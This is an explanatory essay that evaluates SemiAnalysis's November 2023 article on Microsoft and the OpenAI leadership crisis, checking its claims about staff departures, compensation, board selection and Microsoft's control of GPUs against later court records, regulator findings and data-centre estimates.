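# SemiAnalysis's "Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team" (November 2023) and how it held up

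## What did the article claim, and what was happening when it appeared?

On 20 November 2023 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers computer chips and data centres, published *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, by Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball. Three days earlier the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had then announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join it. Patel and Nishball argued that Microsoft had in effect acquired OpenAI's research team without buying OpenAI, and that it had the chips and the legal rights to put that team back to work quickly.

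Altman was back at OpenAI by the end of the next day, so the takeover in the headline never happened. But much of the article is about Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's computers and models, which continued after the crisis.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits everyone. By 2019 its leaders had decided that this would take billions of dollars in computing, and they created a "capped-profit" subsidiary to raise the money. Investors and employees could earn a return up to an agreed multiple of their stake, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money.

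The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Everyone who invested in the subsidiary or worked for it signed papers accepting that OpenAI's Charter, the statement of its mission, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest, and those who did could not vote on matters where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Confino (2023) quoted the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" to explain why the directors could fire Altman without asking investors. Patel and Nishball wrote, more loosely, that the board had no legal obligation to shareholders or really to anything except AI safety, which was right about shareholders but described the mission too narrowly.

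Microsoft had put more money into OpenAI than anyone else. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, lists $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed amount in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, for a total of $13 billion. Microsoft had committed to that total but was paying it out over years. When it first gave an official figure, in an October 2024 filing, it reported "total funding commitments of $13 billion", according to GeekWire. A year later, it had paid $11.6 billion, according to a filing quoted by Deep Quarry. At least $1.4 billion was therefore still unpaid in November 2023, which matters a little because the article discusses what Microsoft could hold back.

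Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board despite its investment. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had given it the right to appoint a director, but it never used that right, and the 2023 agreements dropped it. The Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft was left with only the kind of voting rights that protect any financial investor. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, the board also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology. This structure lasted until October 2025, when the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue its stated mission. Microsoft then held roughly 27% of it, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

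### From the firing to the return

The times below are Pacific. Accounts written on the American east coast or in Europe often put the late-night announcements a day later.

- Friday 17 November. The board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. In the same announcement OpenAI (2023) said that Brockman would give up the chairmanship and keep his job. He quit instead. Microsoft had less than an hour's warning.
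- Sunday 19 November. Talks about bringing Altman back failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who had publicly supported a "slowdown" in AI, as Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) noted. At 11:53 p.m. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, announced that Altman and Brockman "will be joining Microsoft to lead a new advanced AI research team".
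- Monday 20 November. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. SemiAnalysis published its article.
- Tuesday 21 November. Altman was negotiating with Shear and at least one director, Adam D'Angelo, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman, OpenAI Board Open Talks to Negotiate His Possible Return* (2023). At 10:03 p.m. OpenAI announced that he would return as chief executive under a largely new board.
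- Wednesday 29 November. The changes took formal effect. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor (Bret Taylor, the new chairman) welcomed Microsoft as a non-voting observer on the board, a position that it gave up in July 2024.

About 46 hours separate Nadella's post from the announcement that undid it. Patel and Nishball were writing inside that window.

### SemiAnalysis and its evidence

Patel is the founder, chief executive and chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, which was a one-man venture before it grew into a team from 2020 on, according to SemiAnalysis' *Dylan Patel*. Nishball is now its director of research and works on networking and the economics of AI computing, according to SemiAnalysis' *Dan Nishball*. The firm makes money from a newsletter, consulting, and data models that it sells to institutions. By 2026 it was quite influential, and Abram Brown's profile of Patel in The Information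 describes him as having made himself a hybrid of media, tech and investing.

One of those data models bears directly on the article. To estimate how much computing a company has and will have, the firm's analysts track individual data centres through property records, power use, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* puts the number of sites at more than 5,000, up from more than 4,000 in an earlier version of the page. The customers are the largest cloud companies, chip makers and investors. Outsiders cannot inspect the model because the firm sells it rather than publishing it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

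Patel and Nishball supported their figures on Microsoft's chips only with the words "our data shows" and gave no site name, document or image. That is normal for a firm that sells its data, and customers who stake money on the numbers have reason to complain about bad ones. Property records and satellite images can help an analyst estimate how many chips will fit in a building in Arizona, but they don't reveal the terms of a confidential contract or whether several hundred researchers will change employers.

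### The argument in order

Patel and Nishball point out that most of OpenAI's employees, including Murati, publicly backed Altman and Brockman on the Saturday night, which they call "the night of a hundred hearts". Several leaders of the work on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had already resigned. They conclude that a "mass exodus" is under way and that Microsoft's new group will get hundreds of OpenAI's technical people.

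Patel and Nishball then address the objection that people who joined a start-up to get rich will not want to work for Microsoft. OpenAI's employees held Profit Participation Units (PPUs), a substitute for shares that gave them a claim on future profits. They had been about to sell some of these at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and key employees' units were going to be worth $10 million or more. Patel and Nishball assume that the sale will not happen and that the units are worthless. They think Microsoft will probably replace the units with its own shares, vesting over several years, in packages above $10 million for people who had been at OpenAI for some time. They add that Microsoft might even let the new subsidiary issue its own equity.

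Patel and Nishball then turned to compute, the capacity needed to train and run models, which comes mostly from chips known as GPUs. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centres, and most of Microsoft's investment had come as credits for using them rather than as cash. Patel and Nishball believed that Microsoft had been on course to deliver far more compute than its contract required, so it could cut OpenAI back to the contractual minimum and give the difference to Altman's group. They also suggested that Microsoft's lawyers might recover capacity that OpenAI already had. That would be much harder than cutting OpenAI back to the minimum, which the contract allowed, because it would probably mean a legal fight.

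A start-up would have had none of this. SemiAnalysis argued that Altman and Brockman, on their own, would have struggled to get enough GPUs to build a GPT-5-scale model before Anthropic or Google did, and that the leaders in this race pull further ahead the longer they lead.

Finally, Patel and Nishball wrote that Microsoft had full legal rights to the weights of GPT-4 and of the image generator DALL-E 3. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The team would therefore not need to rebuild GPT-4 at Microsoft, as it would at a start-up. Patel and Nishball did not know whether Microsoft could also lawfully use OpenAI's training data and code. If it could, they expected work to resume almost immediately. If not, they estimated a delay of four to six months, compared with more than a year at a start-up.

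The people are the same in both cases, so the gap of more than six months between those estimates is in effect Patel and Nishball's estimate of how much time Microsoft's chips and weights would save. They do not show how they arrived at either number. Their emphasis is also somewhat inconsistent, since they title the section on GPUs "Compute Is King" but explain the short delay at Microsoft by saying "Talent is everything."

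The article's other claims depend to different degrees on the first step, OpenAI's researchers moving to Microsoft. If the researchers stayed, Microsoft would have nobody to compensate and no new team to supply. But whether Microsoft could limit OpenAI's compute, and whether it held rights to the weights, did not depend on what Altman decided.

### Firm and tentative claims

Patel and Nishball are careful about pay and contracts, using "likely", "we believe" and "a few big question marks", but they write as if the staff had already joined Microsoft. The opening lines say that Nadella "has ended up with the core OpenAI research team absorbed into Microsoft", and a later passage says that "now there is a new subsidiary within Microsoft". Nadella's own words, which they quote, were in the future tense. That same Monday the news site The Verge was reporting that the move was in a "holding pattern",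 according to Neowin's *Believe it or not, Sam Altman might actually return to OpenAI*.

Many others also treated Altman, at least, as hired. Fortune described him and Brockman as Microsoft's "newest employees" that morning, and the Competition and Markets Authority still wrote in 2025 of Microsoft "temporarily hiring him". The article's larger assumption was that several hundred researchers would follow the two executives, when those researchers had so far only threatened to leave.

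Patel and Nishball also trimmed Nadella's statements in a way that favours their reading. They quote his line of 17 November about having "full access to everything we need" and call it a thinly veiled threat to OpenAI's new leadership. In the full sentence on Microsoft's blog, Nadella also says that the company remains committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team". In his statement of 19 November, he likewise commits to OpenAI and welcomes Shear before mentioning Altman. Some of this is corporate courtesy, but it is also what a chief executive would write if he wanted to keep both OpenAI and its former leaders, which is how Fortune read the situation at the time.

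Sorted by the kind of support behind them, the main claims are these:

| Claim | Kind | How firmly Patel and Nishball put it |
|---|---|---|
| The board fired Altman without consulting Microsoft or other investors | Reported fact | Flatly |
| Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and other leaders of the GPT-4 work have quit | Reported fact | Flatly |
| Microsoft plans to spend more than $50 billion a year on data centres | Firm's own data, though without the words "our data" | Flatly |
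| One Arizona site will have more than 75,000 GPUs by mid-2024, and Microsoft will buy more than 400,000 GPUs directly that year | Firm's own data | Flatly |
| Microsoft was going to give OpenAI more compute than the contract required | Legal guess | "We believe" |
| Microsoft can withhold planned compute, or take back what it has delivered | Legal guess | "Likely" for the first, "possible" for the second |
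| Microsoft has full rights to the weights of GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 | Legal guess | Flatly, with no source |
| Hundreds of technical staff will move to Microsoft | Forecast | Flatly |
| The sale of PPUs is off, and Microsoft will make up the loss in its own equity | Forecast | Flatly for the first, "likely" for the second |
| The team loses at most four to six months at Microsoft, but more than a year at a start-up | Forecast | As an estimate |
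| Microsoft will have to order still more GPUs | Forecast | "Very likely" |
| OpenAI's project to design its own chips is finished | Forecast | "Effectively dead" |

Both reported facts were correct. The Competition and Markets Authority confirmed that Microsoft had no say in the dismissal, and Pachocki and Sidor had resigned, although both were back at OpenAI by 29 November.

The article gives the project in the last row only a few lines. Patel and Nishball thought that it could not survive without Altman and certain colleagues, and that its ambitions would be easier to realise inside Microsoft, which had its own chips. The public text ends there, at a paywall. The title also mentions an "OpenAI Rump State", presumably what would have remained of the company after the departures, but there is no way to check what they predicted for it without the paid part.

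## Would OpenAI's staff have moved to Microsoft?

Altman returned before any of OpenAI's researchers had to choose between employers, so the forecast that hundreds of them would go to Microsoft was never really tested. Court records released in 2026 show how far Microsoft had got with its plans and what it expected to pay. There is less evidence about what the staff wanted, and much of it comes from anonymous sources.

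### The share sale

Patel and Nishball expected Microsoft to win over the long-serving staff with packages of $10 million or more, since the sale of PPUs was lost. The packages would probably come with large bonuses tied to the new team's riskier bets. They dismissed the objection that start-up people would not want to work for Microsoft as "quite moot".

Others also expected the sale to fail. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' units at an $86 billion valuation, and the offer was due to close in early December. On the day the SemiAnalysis article appeared, Fortune (2023) reported that nobody had wired any money yet and that the deal was "as good as dead without Altman back at OpenAI".

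Patel and Nishball treated the loss of the share sale as final, which would have been a good reason to take Microsoft's money. But if the sale depended on Altman, employees could rescue it by getting him back, and they had good reason to try that before considering a move. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, by Heeter and Clark in The Information, reported that the sale was on again as soon as he returned. It closed in February 2024 at the original $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

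### Musk v. Altman

Most of what is known about Microsoft's side of that weekend comes from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its first years. He alleged that Altman and Brockman broke a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a money-making business, and that Microsoft aided and abetted them. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

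On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had aided and abetted anything, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk vowed to appeal.

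So the verdict doesn't help in judging what Microsoft did in November 2023, and the evidence has to be assessed separately. GeekWire, whose reporters went through more than 200 of the documents, describes the exhibits as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. The witnesses also had their own interests. Nadella and Altman were defending themselves and their companies, and the former directors were explaining a decision that had gone badly for them. Texts and emails from that weekend deserve more trust than testimony given two and a half years later. The Competition and Markets Authority's inquiry provides an outside check because it drew on internal documents from both companies, although the published decision is heavily redacted.

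### What Microsoft had ready

At 7:42 on the morning after the firing, Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free to talk, adding, "I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening he forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, and Altman replied "kk". Smith's team had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (RAI stands for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and would file the papers as soon as the Washington state office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

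All this happened within about a day and a half of the firing. GeekWire published the texts only after they became exhibits, so Patel and Nishball could not have seen them when they wrote on the Monday that a new subsidiary now existed within Microsoft. No one had yet announced the company in detail, and their account of it was close to the truth, though their account of its staff was not.

Microsoft also calculated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity, as Nadella confirmed in a deposition. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so that is around $32 million per employee, more than three times the $10 million at the low end of the packages in Patel and Nishball's article.

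The two numbers are compatible. Patel and Nishball gave a minimum for long-serving people, while $32 million is an average over everyone, which a few early employees with very large holdings could raise considerably. But the public part of the article doesn't suggest a total bill this large, nearly double the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI over the previous four years. The article's guess that Microsoft would pay whatever the staff stood to lose was broadly right, though if anything it underestimated the amount.

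Patel and Nishball were wrong to describe the hiring as a masterstroke. Nadella said in the deposition that it "was definitely not my preferred thing". In his view, the worst outcome was that the staff would leave for Microsoft's competitors. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he said at the trial that "we wanted to hang on to the band" and named Google and Musk's company, xAI, among the places he did not want Altman and Brockman to end up.

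Nadella's account fits what he did at the time, although he had a motive to give it, because Microsoft was accused of helping to capture a charity. He and his colleagues spent 21 November helping Altman put together a board that would take him back. If Nadella had wanted the team for Microsoft, it would have made more sense to let Altman's talks with the board fail.

### 747 signatures

By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board gave way, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director who had voted to fire Altman three days earlier, was among those calling for the board's removal.

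In the text quoted by Fortune (2023), the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign", which did not commit them to leaving. They also wrote that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees" at the new subsidiary. Microsoft did not confirm this publicly until 6:31 the next morning, when Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, published a post promising a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one.

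The only direct evidence of how many employees would have moved is a December 2023 Business Insider story based on interviews with current and former staff. This section relies on other outlets' summaries of that story. According to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*, one former employee called the Microsoft plan a bluff, and others said they felt pressure to sign the open letter. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) adds that employees saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic and did not want to lose the chance to sell their shares at the $86 billion valuation.

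Some also doubted that Microsoft would pay. Its promise to match their compensation was only verbal, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, and the plan had angered Microsoft's own employees, who had just been through layoffs and a salary freeze. The same summary puts a typical OpenAI equity package at $2 million over four years, far below the article's $10 million and the $32 million average. Part of the gap may come from growth in the units' value after OpenAI granted them, but the gap also suggests that the packages in the article are much more typical of senior and early staff than of the ordinary signatory.

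These interviews have an obvious weakness. By December the crisis was over and the share sale was back on, so people could easily tell a reporter that they had been bluffing, and perhaps believe it. They might have acted differently if Altman had been at Microsoft for good, the sale had been cancelled and their friends had been resigning, because most of the reasons for staying would have disappeared.

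Patel and Nishball's forecast also required far fewer than 97% of staff to leave. If two thirds of the signatories were bluffing, about 250 people would still have left, which roughly matches the "hundreds" in the forecast, though not all of them would have been technical staff. The forecast was therefore reasonable if the board held out. Their mistake was not stating this assumption when nearly everyone involved, including Microsoft, was trying to make the board give way.

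### Choosing a new board

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman texted Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish". The remaining directors were prepared to discuss his return, and the discussion was now mainly about who would sit on the board. Over the day, Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible candidates. The thread was first made public with the candidates' names redacted, and the names came out only when Nadella testified.

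Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. He proposed Bing Gordon, a games industry veteran, but Nadella pointed out that Gordon had long served on Amazon's board. GeekWire reported that Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024.

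Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. When Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers, Smith objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to "save this", and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. Summers joined that first board, which included none of the people GeekWire lists as Microsoft's suggestions.

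Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof that Microsoft had influence over the nonprofit's board without a formal role on it. One of them, Marc Toberoff, told reporters that a giant for-profit corporation had been "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Another, Steven Molo, pressed Altman on his conditions for returning, which included removing the old directors and vetting new ones with Nadella's approval (California Insider, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). Musk's side also asked Nadella why nobody he had suggested came from AI safety. He answered that safety had not been the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

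Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, according to GeekWire. Taylor, who by then chaired the nonprofit, said the outgoing directors had technically appointed their successors. The Competition and Markets Authority's findings were closer to Nadella's account. It found that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors, that Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board only after the directors had agreed in principle to take him back, and that Microsoft's role in choosing the board was "not decisive".

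Both sides describe the texts correctly, but the argument that the directors could have ignored Nadella is weaker than it sounds. Altman, who was negotiating with them, plainly did not feel free to ignore him, since he asked whether Microsoft could live with the result. Microsoft's objections reached the board as part of what Altman would accept. On this evidence, Microsoft could keep people with ties to its rivals off the board but could not pick its members, and it dropped an objection when pressing it might have wrecked the deal.

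### A threat that nobody carried out

The directors who had dismissed Altman gave two accounts of why they gave in. Sutskever had written a report for the board accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and the board voted 4-0 to fire him. Sutskever testified that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called it "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

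Helen Toner, another of the four, gave Microsoft a larger role. Luciano-Adams reported her testimony that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the nonprofit's mission, because it made the threat of a mass departure much more believable and so gave Altman more leverage. Toner has some reason to stress outside pressure, which makes the board's retreat look less like its own failure. But the Competition and Markets Authority, which had no such reason, also concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. It called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver", because OpenAI's executives and staff had organised the revolt themselves.

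The order of events supports that division. Scott wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman that they would resign, but they had nowhere to go. Leaving for a start-up with no computers and no product would have meant giving up their PPUs without any certain return, and the directors could reasonably have doubted that many would do it. Microsoft's offer removed most of that cost.

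It also made the threat self-reinforcing. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* compared the letter to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. The commenter argued that every signature lowered the likely value of everyone's PPUs, which made signing more attractive to the next person. A bank run is probably a closer comparison, because an employee's best choice depended on what the others were expected to do. If everyone else was likely to stay, the units would keep their value and there was good reason to stay too, but if many were likely to leave, there was good reason to leave early. To take the threat seriously, the directors therefore needed to believe only that a first group of important researchers would go and that the rest would then have little to stay for, not that 747 people preferred Microsoft.

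The offer worked as a credible threat, and almost everyone except the directors did better than they would have if the staff had moved. Microsoft kept its partner and saved $25 billion. The staff kept their units in OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion by May 2026, according to AP, although later share issues diluted each stake, so its value grew less than the company's.

The board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive. It used that power lawfully, and no investor could outvote it. But the power was meant to control how OpenAI developed AI, which depended on the researchers staying to work under someone else. Once Microsoft, which had enough money and computers, had offered to hire all of them, the directors risked keeping a nonprofit with its mission intact but almost no one to carry it out, while the same people did the same work at Microsoft without a nonprofit board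 overseeing them.

A board that had prepared a successor and was willing to give the staff its reasons might still have kept enough people to call their bluff. OpenAI's board told Murati, its choice as interim chief executive, about Altman's dismissal only the night before, and Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement about candour.

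## How much power did control of the GPUs give Microsoft?

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's researchers was believable partly because Microsoft already owned the computers they used. Patel and Nishball argued that Microsoft could also take computing capacity away from OpenAI and give it to Altman's new group.

### From credits to a surplus

The compute credits that Patel and Nishball describe could be used only on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI therefore had to wait for whatever machines Microsoft installed, whereas cash would have let it go to Amazon or Google after a quarrel.

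The contract set the sizes of the supercomputers that Microsoft had to deliver, so Microsoft could safely redirect only the capacity it had planned beyond them. Its power therefore depended on the size of that surplus, and Patel and Nishball gave no figure for it. If Microsoft planned to deliver 75,000 GPUs and the contract promised 70,000, the surplus of 5,000 would have been useless to a team that wanted to train GPT-5, but if the contract promised only 25,000, the surplus of 50,000 would have been one of the largest training clusters in the world.

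SemiAnalysis had even less evidence for its guess that Microsoft might have a legal way to take back capacity it had already delivered. It cited only the quality of Microsoft's lawyers, not a contract clause that would allow this. Microsoft would probably have had to show that OpenAI had broken the contract, which would have been difficult because the board had the right to fire its chief executive without asking investors.

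A few lines after describing the surplus, Patel and Nishball forecast that Microsoft's GPU orders "will have to go up yet again", because it would have to fulfil OpenAI's contract and supply the new group. But a surplus big enough for the new group would have made extra orders unnecessary. The two claims are consistent if the surplus was a stopgap until new chips arrived, although Microsoft would then have ended up paying for two leading AI labs.

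Nadella's testimony at the 2026 trial suggests how hard that would have been. He said, according to GeekWire, that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. He was explaining the decision to invest another $10 billion, which Microsoft was already preparing in 2022, so this isn't direct evidence about November 2023. Stressing what Microsoft had given up also suited his defence.

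Still, if GPUs were that scarce, Microsoft had no idle ones to give Altman. Patel and Nishball never said it did, since they measured the surplus against OpenAI's contract, not Microsoft's needs. Scarcity made Microsoft's control over who got GPUs more valuable, but it also meant that every GPU for the new group would have come from OpenAI, Microsoft's own products or other Azure customers.

### The GPU counts

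Patel and Nishball's forecast that Microsoft would directly buy more than 400,000 GPUs in 2024 held up well. The consultancy Omdia later put the number at 485,000, according to the trade publication DCD, compared with 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google, which relies heavily on its own chips.

The two figures cover slightly different things. Omdia's covers only Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Patel and Nishball's covers GPUs of any type, but leaves out the tens of thousands they expected Microsoft to rent from CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle. Both are outside estimates, but the margin is wide enough that the forecast was almost certainly right.

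Most of those chips were never meant for OpenAI. Patel and Nishball wrote in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* (May 2024) that Microsoft was spending more than $50 billion a year on AI data centres, with over $10 billion of that going directly to OpenAI's capacity. The majority went to Microsoft's internal workloads, largely running OpenAI's models inside its own products. So Microsoft could have equipped Altman's group from its own share without clawing back any of OpenAI's, though that would have left less for its Copilot assistants.

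But a training run needs its GPUs close together. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, explain that each group of GPUs processes a small batch of data, then combines its results with those of all the other groups before any group can start the next batch. Long distances between sites slow down every step. Chips spread across dozens of sites to answer Copilot requests are therefore a poor substitute for one very large site, and the site that mattered most in 2023 was in Arizona.

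Patel and Nishball expected it to have more than 75,000 GPUs by the middle of 2024. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, a record that the research group compiled from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures, gives these estimates:

| Date | Buildings operating | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| January 2025 | 2 | 58,000 | 81 MW |
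| September 2025 | 4 | 205,000 | 202 MW |

A chip's H100-equivalent is the number of H100s with the same peak performance. On these figures, the site had under 40% of the forecast number in mid-2024 and passed 75,000 between seven and fifteen months late.

SemiAnalysis's later account is similar. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) describe one building with H100s in 2023, a second with H200s in 2024, and two more in 2025 with Nvidia's next-generation GB200s. They estimate about 130,000 GPUs in all. That is compatible with Epoch AI's 205,000, because each of the newer chips counts as more than two H100s.

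Epoch AI may have dated the second building too late, because it estimated the opening date by interpolating between satellite images. But two full buildings would have held only 58,000 H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's estimated power per chip, 75,000 H100s would need about 100 MW, and the two buildings had 81 MW. Epoch AI lists a SemiAnalysis article among its sources, so its records are not fully independent of SemiAnalysis, but this gives little reason to suspect bias against the forecast.

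SemiAnalysis was therefore right about how many chips Microsoft would buy, but its date for the site planned for OpenAI's next model was about a year too early. The wrong date matters more here, because Altman's group would have been waiting for the same buildings.

### A start-up's chances, and GPT-5 in 2024

Musk's company xAI is a fairly good test of the claim that a start-up would have struggled to get enough GPUs. It started in 2023, raised $6 billion in May 2024, and that summer began training on a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said the cluster took 122 days to build.

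A well-funded start-up could have paid for a project like that. Epoch AI estimates that the first Goodyear building, with 29,000 H100-equivalents, cost $1.5 billion. At that rate, 100,000 would cost roughly $5 billion. Altman could probably have raised the money, since he would have had much of the team behind GPT-4 and investors had just been willing to value OpenAI at $86 billion.

Getting the chips would have been harder. Musk could draw on his own fortune and on Tesla, which was already a large buyer of GPUs. Omdia estimated that Tesla and xAI together bought about 200,000 Hopper chips in 2024. But the shortage was easing. In May 2024, Patel and Nishball reported that H100 rental prices were falling every month and that medium-sized clusters were becoming much easier to find.

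Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that the leading training clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs that year. A start-up that matched xAI's timetable would have caught up with the leaders on hardware in under a year. This counts against the article's idea of a "runaway escape velocity" that would leave newcomers ever further behind, although one case with an unusually rich founder doesn't prove that Altman would have managed it. SemiAnalysis was right that joining Microsoft would have been faster, but it probably overestimated how long the advantage would last.

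SemiAnalysis also assumed that the team, once at Microsoft, would build GPT-5 in 2024. The team stayed together at OpenAI, lost only a few days and kept its access to Microsoft's data centres, but GPT-5 still took much longer. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and probably did much of the work on it in 2024, since companies usually finish training a model some time before they release it. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, more than seven months after the end of the forecast period. The late Arizona buildings may have contributed to the delay, but the research could also have been harder than outsiders expected.

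### OpenAI finds other suppliers

Microsoft's power over OpenAI's compute depended on OpenAI having nowhere else to go, and that changed within two years.

In early 2024 there were rumours of "Stargate", a $100 billion supercomputer that Microsoft would build for OpenAI. Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Microsoft meant to put it in Wisconsin, where the first phase was still not running in November 2025, more than two years after the ground-breaking. Oracle, which got the first $100 billion Stargate contract, broke ground in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and had begun operations there by September 2025.

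According to Ontiveros and colleagues, Microsoft also stopped signing new data-centre leases after mid-2024 and paused more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity that it would otherwise have built by 2028. They blame the pullback on poor execution and a lack of belief in AI, but they also give a more reasonable motive. If Microsoft had taken all of OpenAI's business, OpenAI would have made up close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years, at lower margins than Azure usually earned.

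In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, with a headline figure of $500 billion. SemiAnalysis was sceptical and considered only the first phase certain, which was a portion of the $100 billion committed. At the same time, Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and instead received a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new computing business before going to anyone else.

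Microsoft gave up that right after nine months, under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025. In the same agreement, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Within a week, OpenAI had also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, OpenAI's contracts with Oracle were worth more than $420 billion, which is more than the Azure and Amazon commitments combined.

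SemiAnalysis later revised its view of Microsoft. In May 2024, Patel and Nishball still thought the company could use its computers against OpenAI, and they reported plans for a 100,000-GPU cluster for Microsoft's own researchers, though they said they were playing devil's advocate in much of that article. Eighteen months later, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote about "Microsoft's fumble" and said the company had trained its first large in-house model on 15,000 H100s. Microsoft could send compute elsewhere, as the 2023 article said, but it seems to have used that power sparingly. Its refusal to build more for OpenAI mostly created business for Oracle.

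Meanwhile, Microsoft came to need OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI brought it $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). In the year to June, OpenAI brought it $24.1 billion, or about $6 billion a quarter. Bloomberg estimated that this was about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to Yang's *Microsoft's AI revenue relies heavily on OpenAI*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

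The totals include both OpenAI's revenue-share payments and its cloud bills, and Microsoft has not said how much comes from each. Withholding computers would directly reduce only the cloud payments, although OpenAI would also have less revenue to share. In 2023, OpenAI paid for Azure largely with credits that Microsoft had given it, so cutting deliveries would have cost Microsoft little in sales. By late 2026, doing so would have endangered a large and fast-growing part of Microsoft's income.

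### The chip project

The article called OpenAI's chip project "effectively dead", but Altman came back, so nobody knows whether the project would have survived his departure. It may not have made much progress by then anyway. In June 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI's chip work had "essentially amounted to a lot of talking", but that this had since changed.

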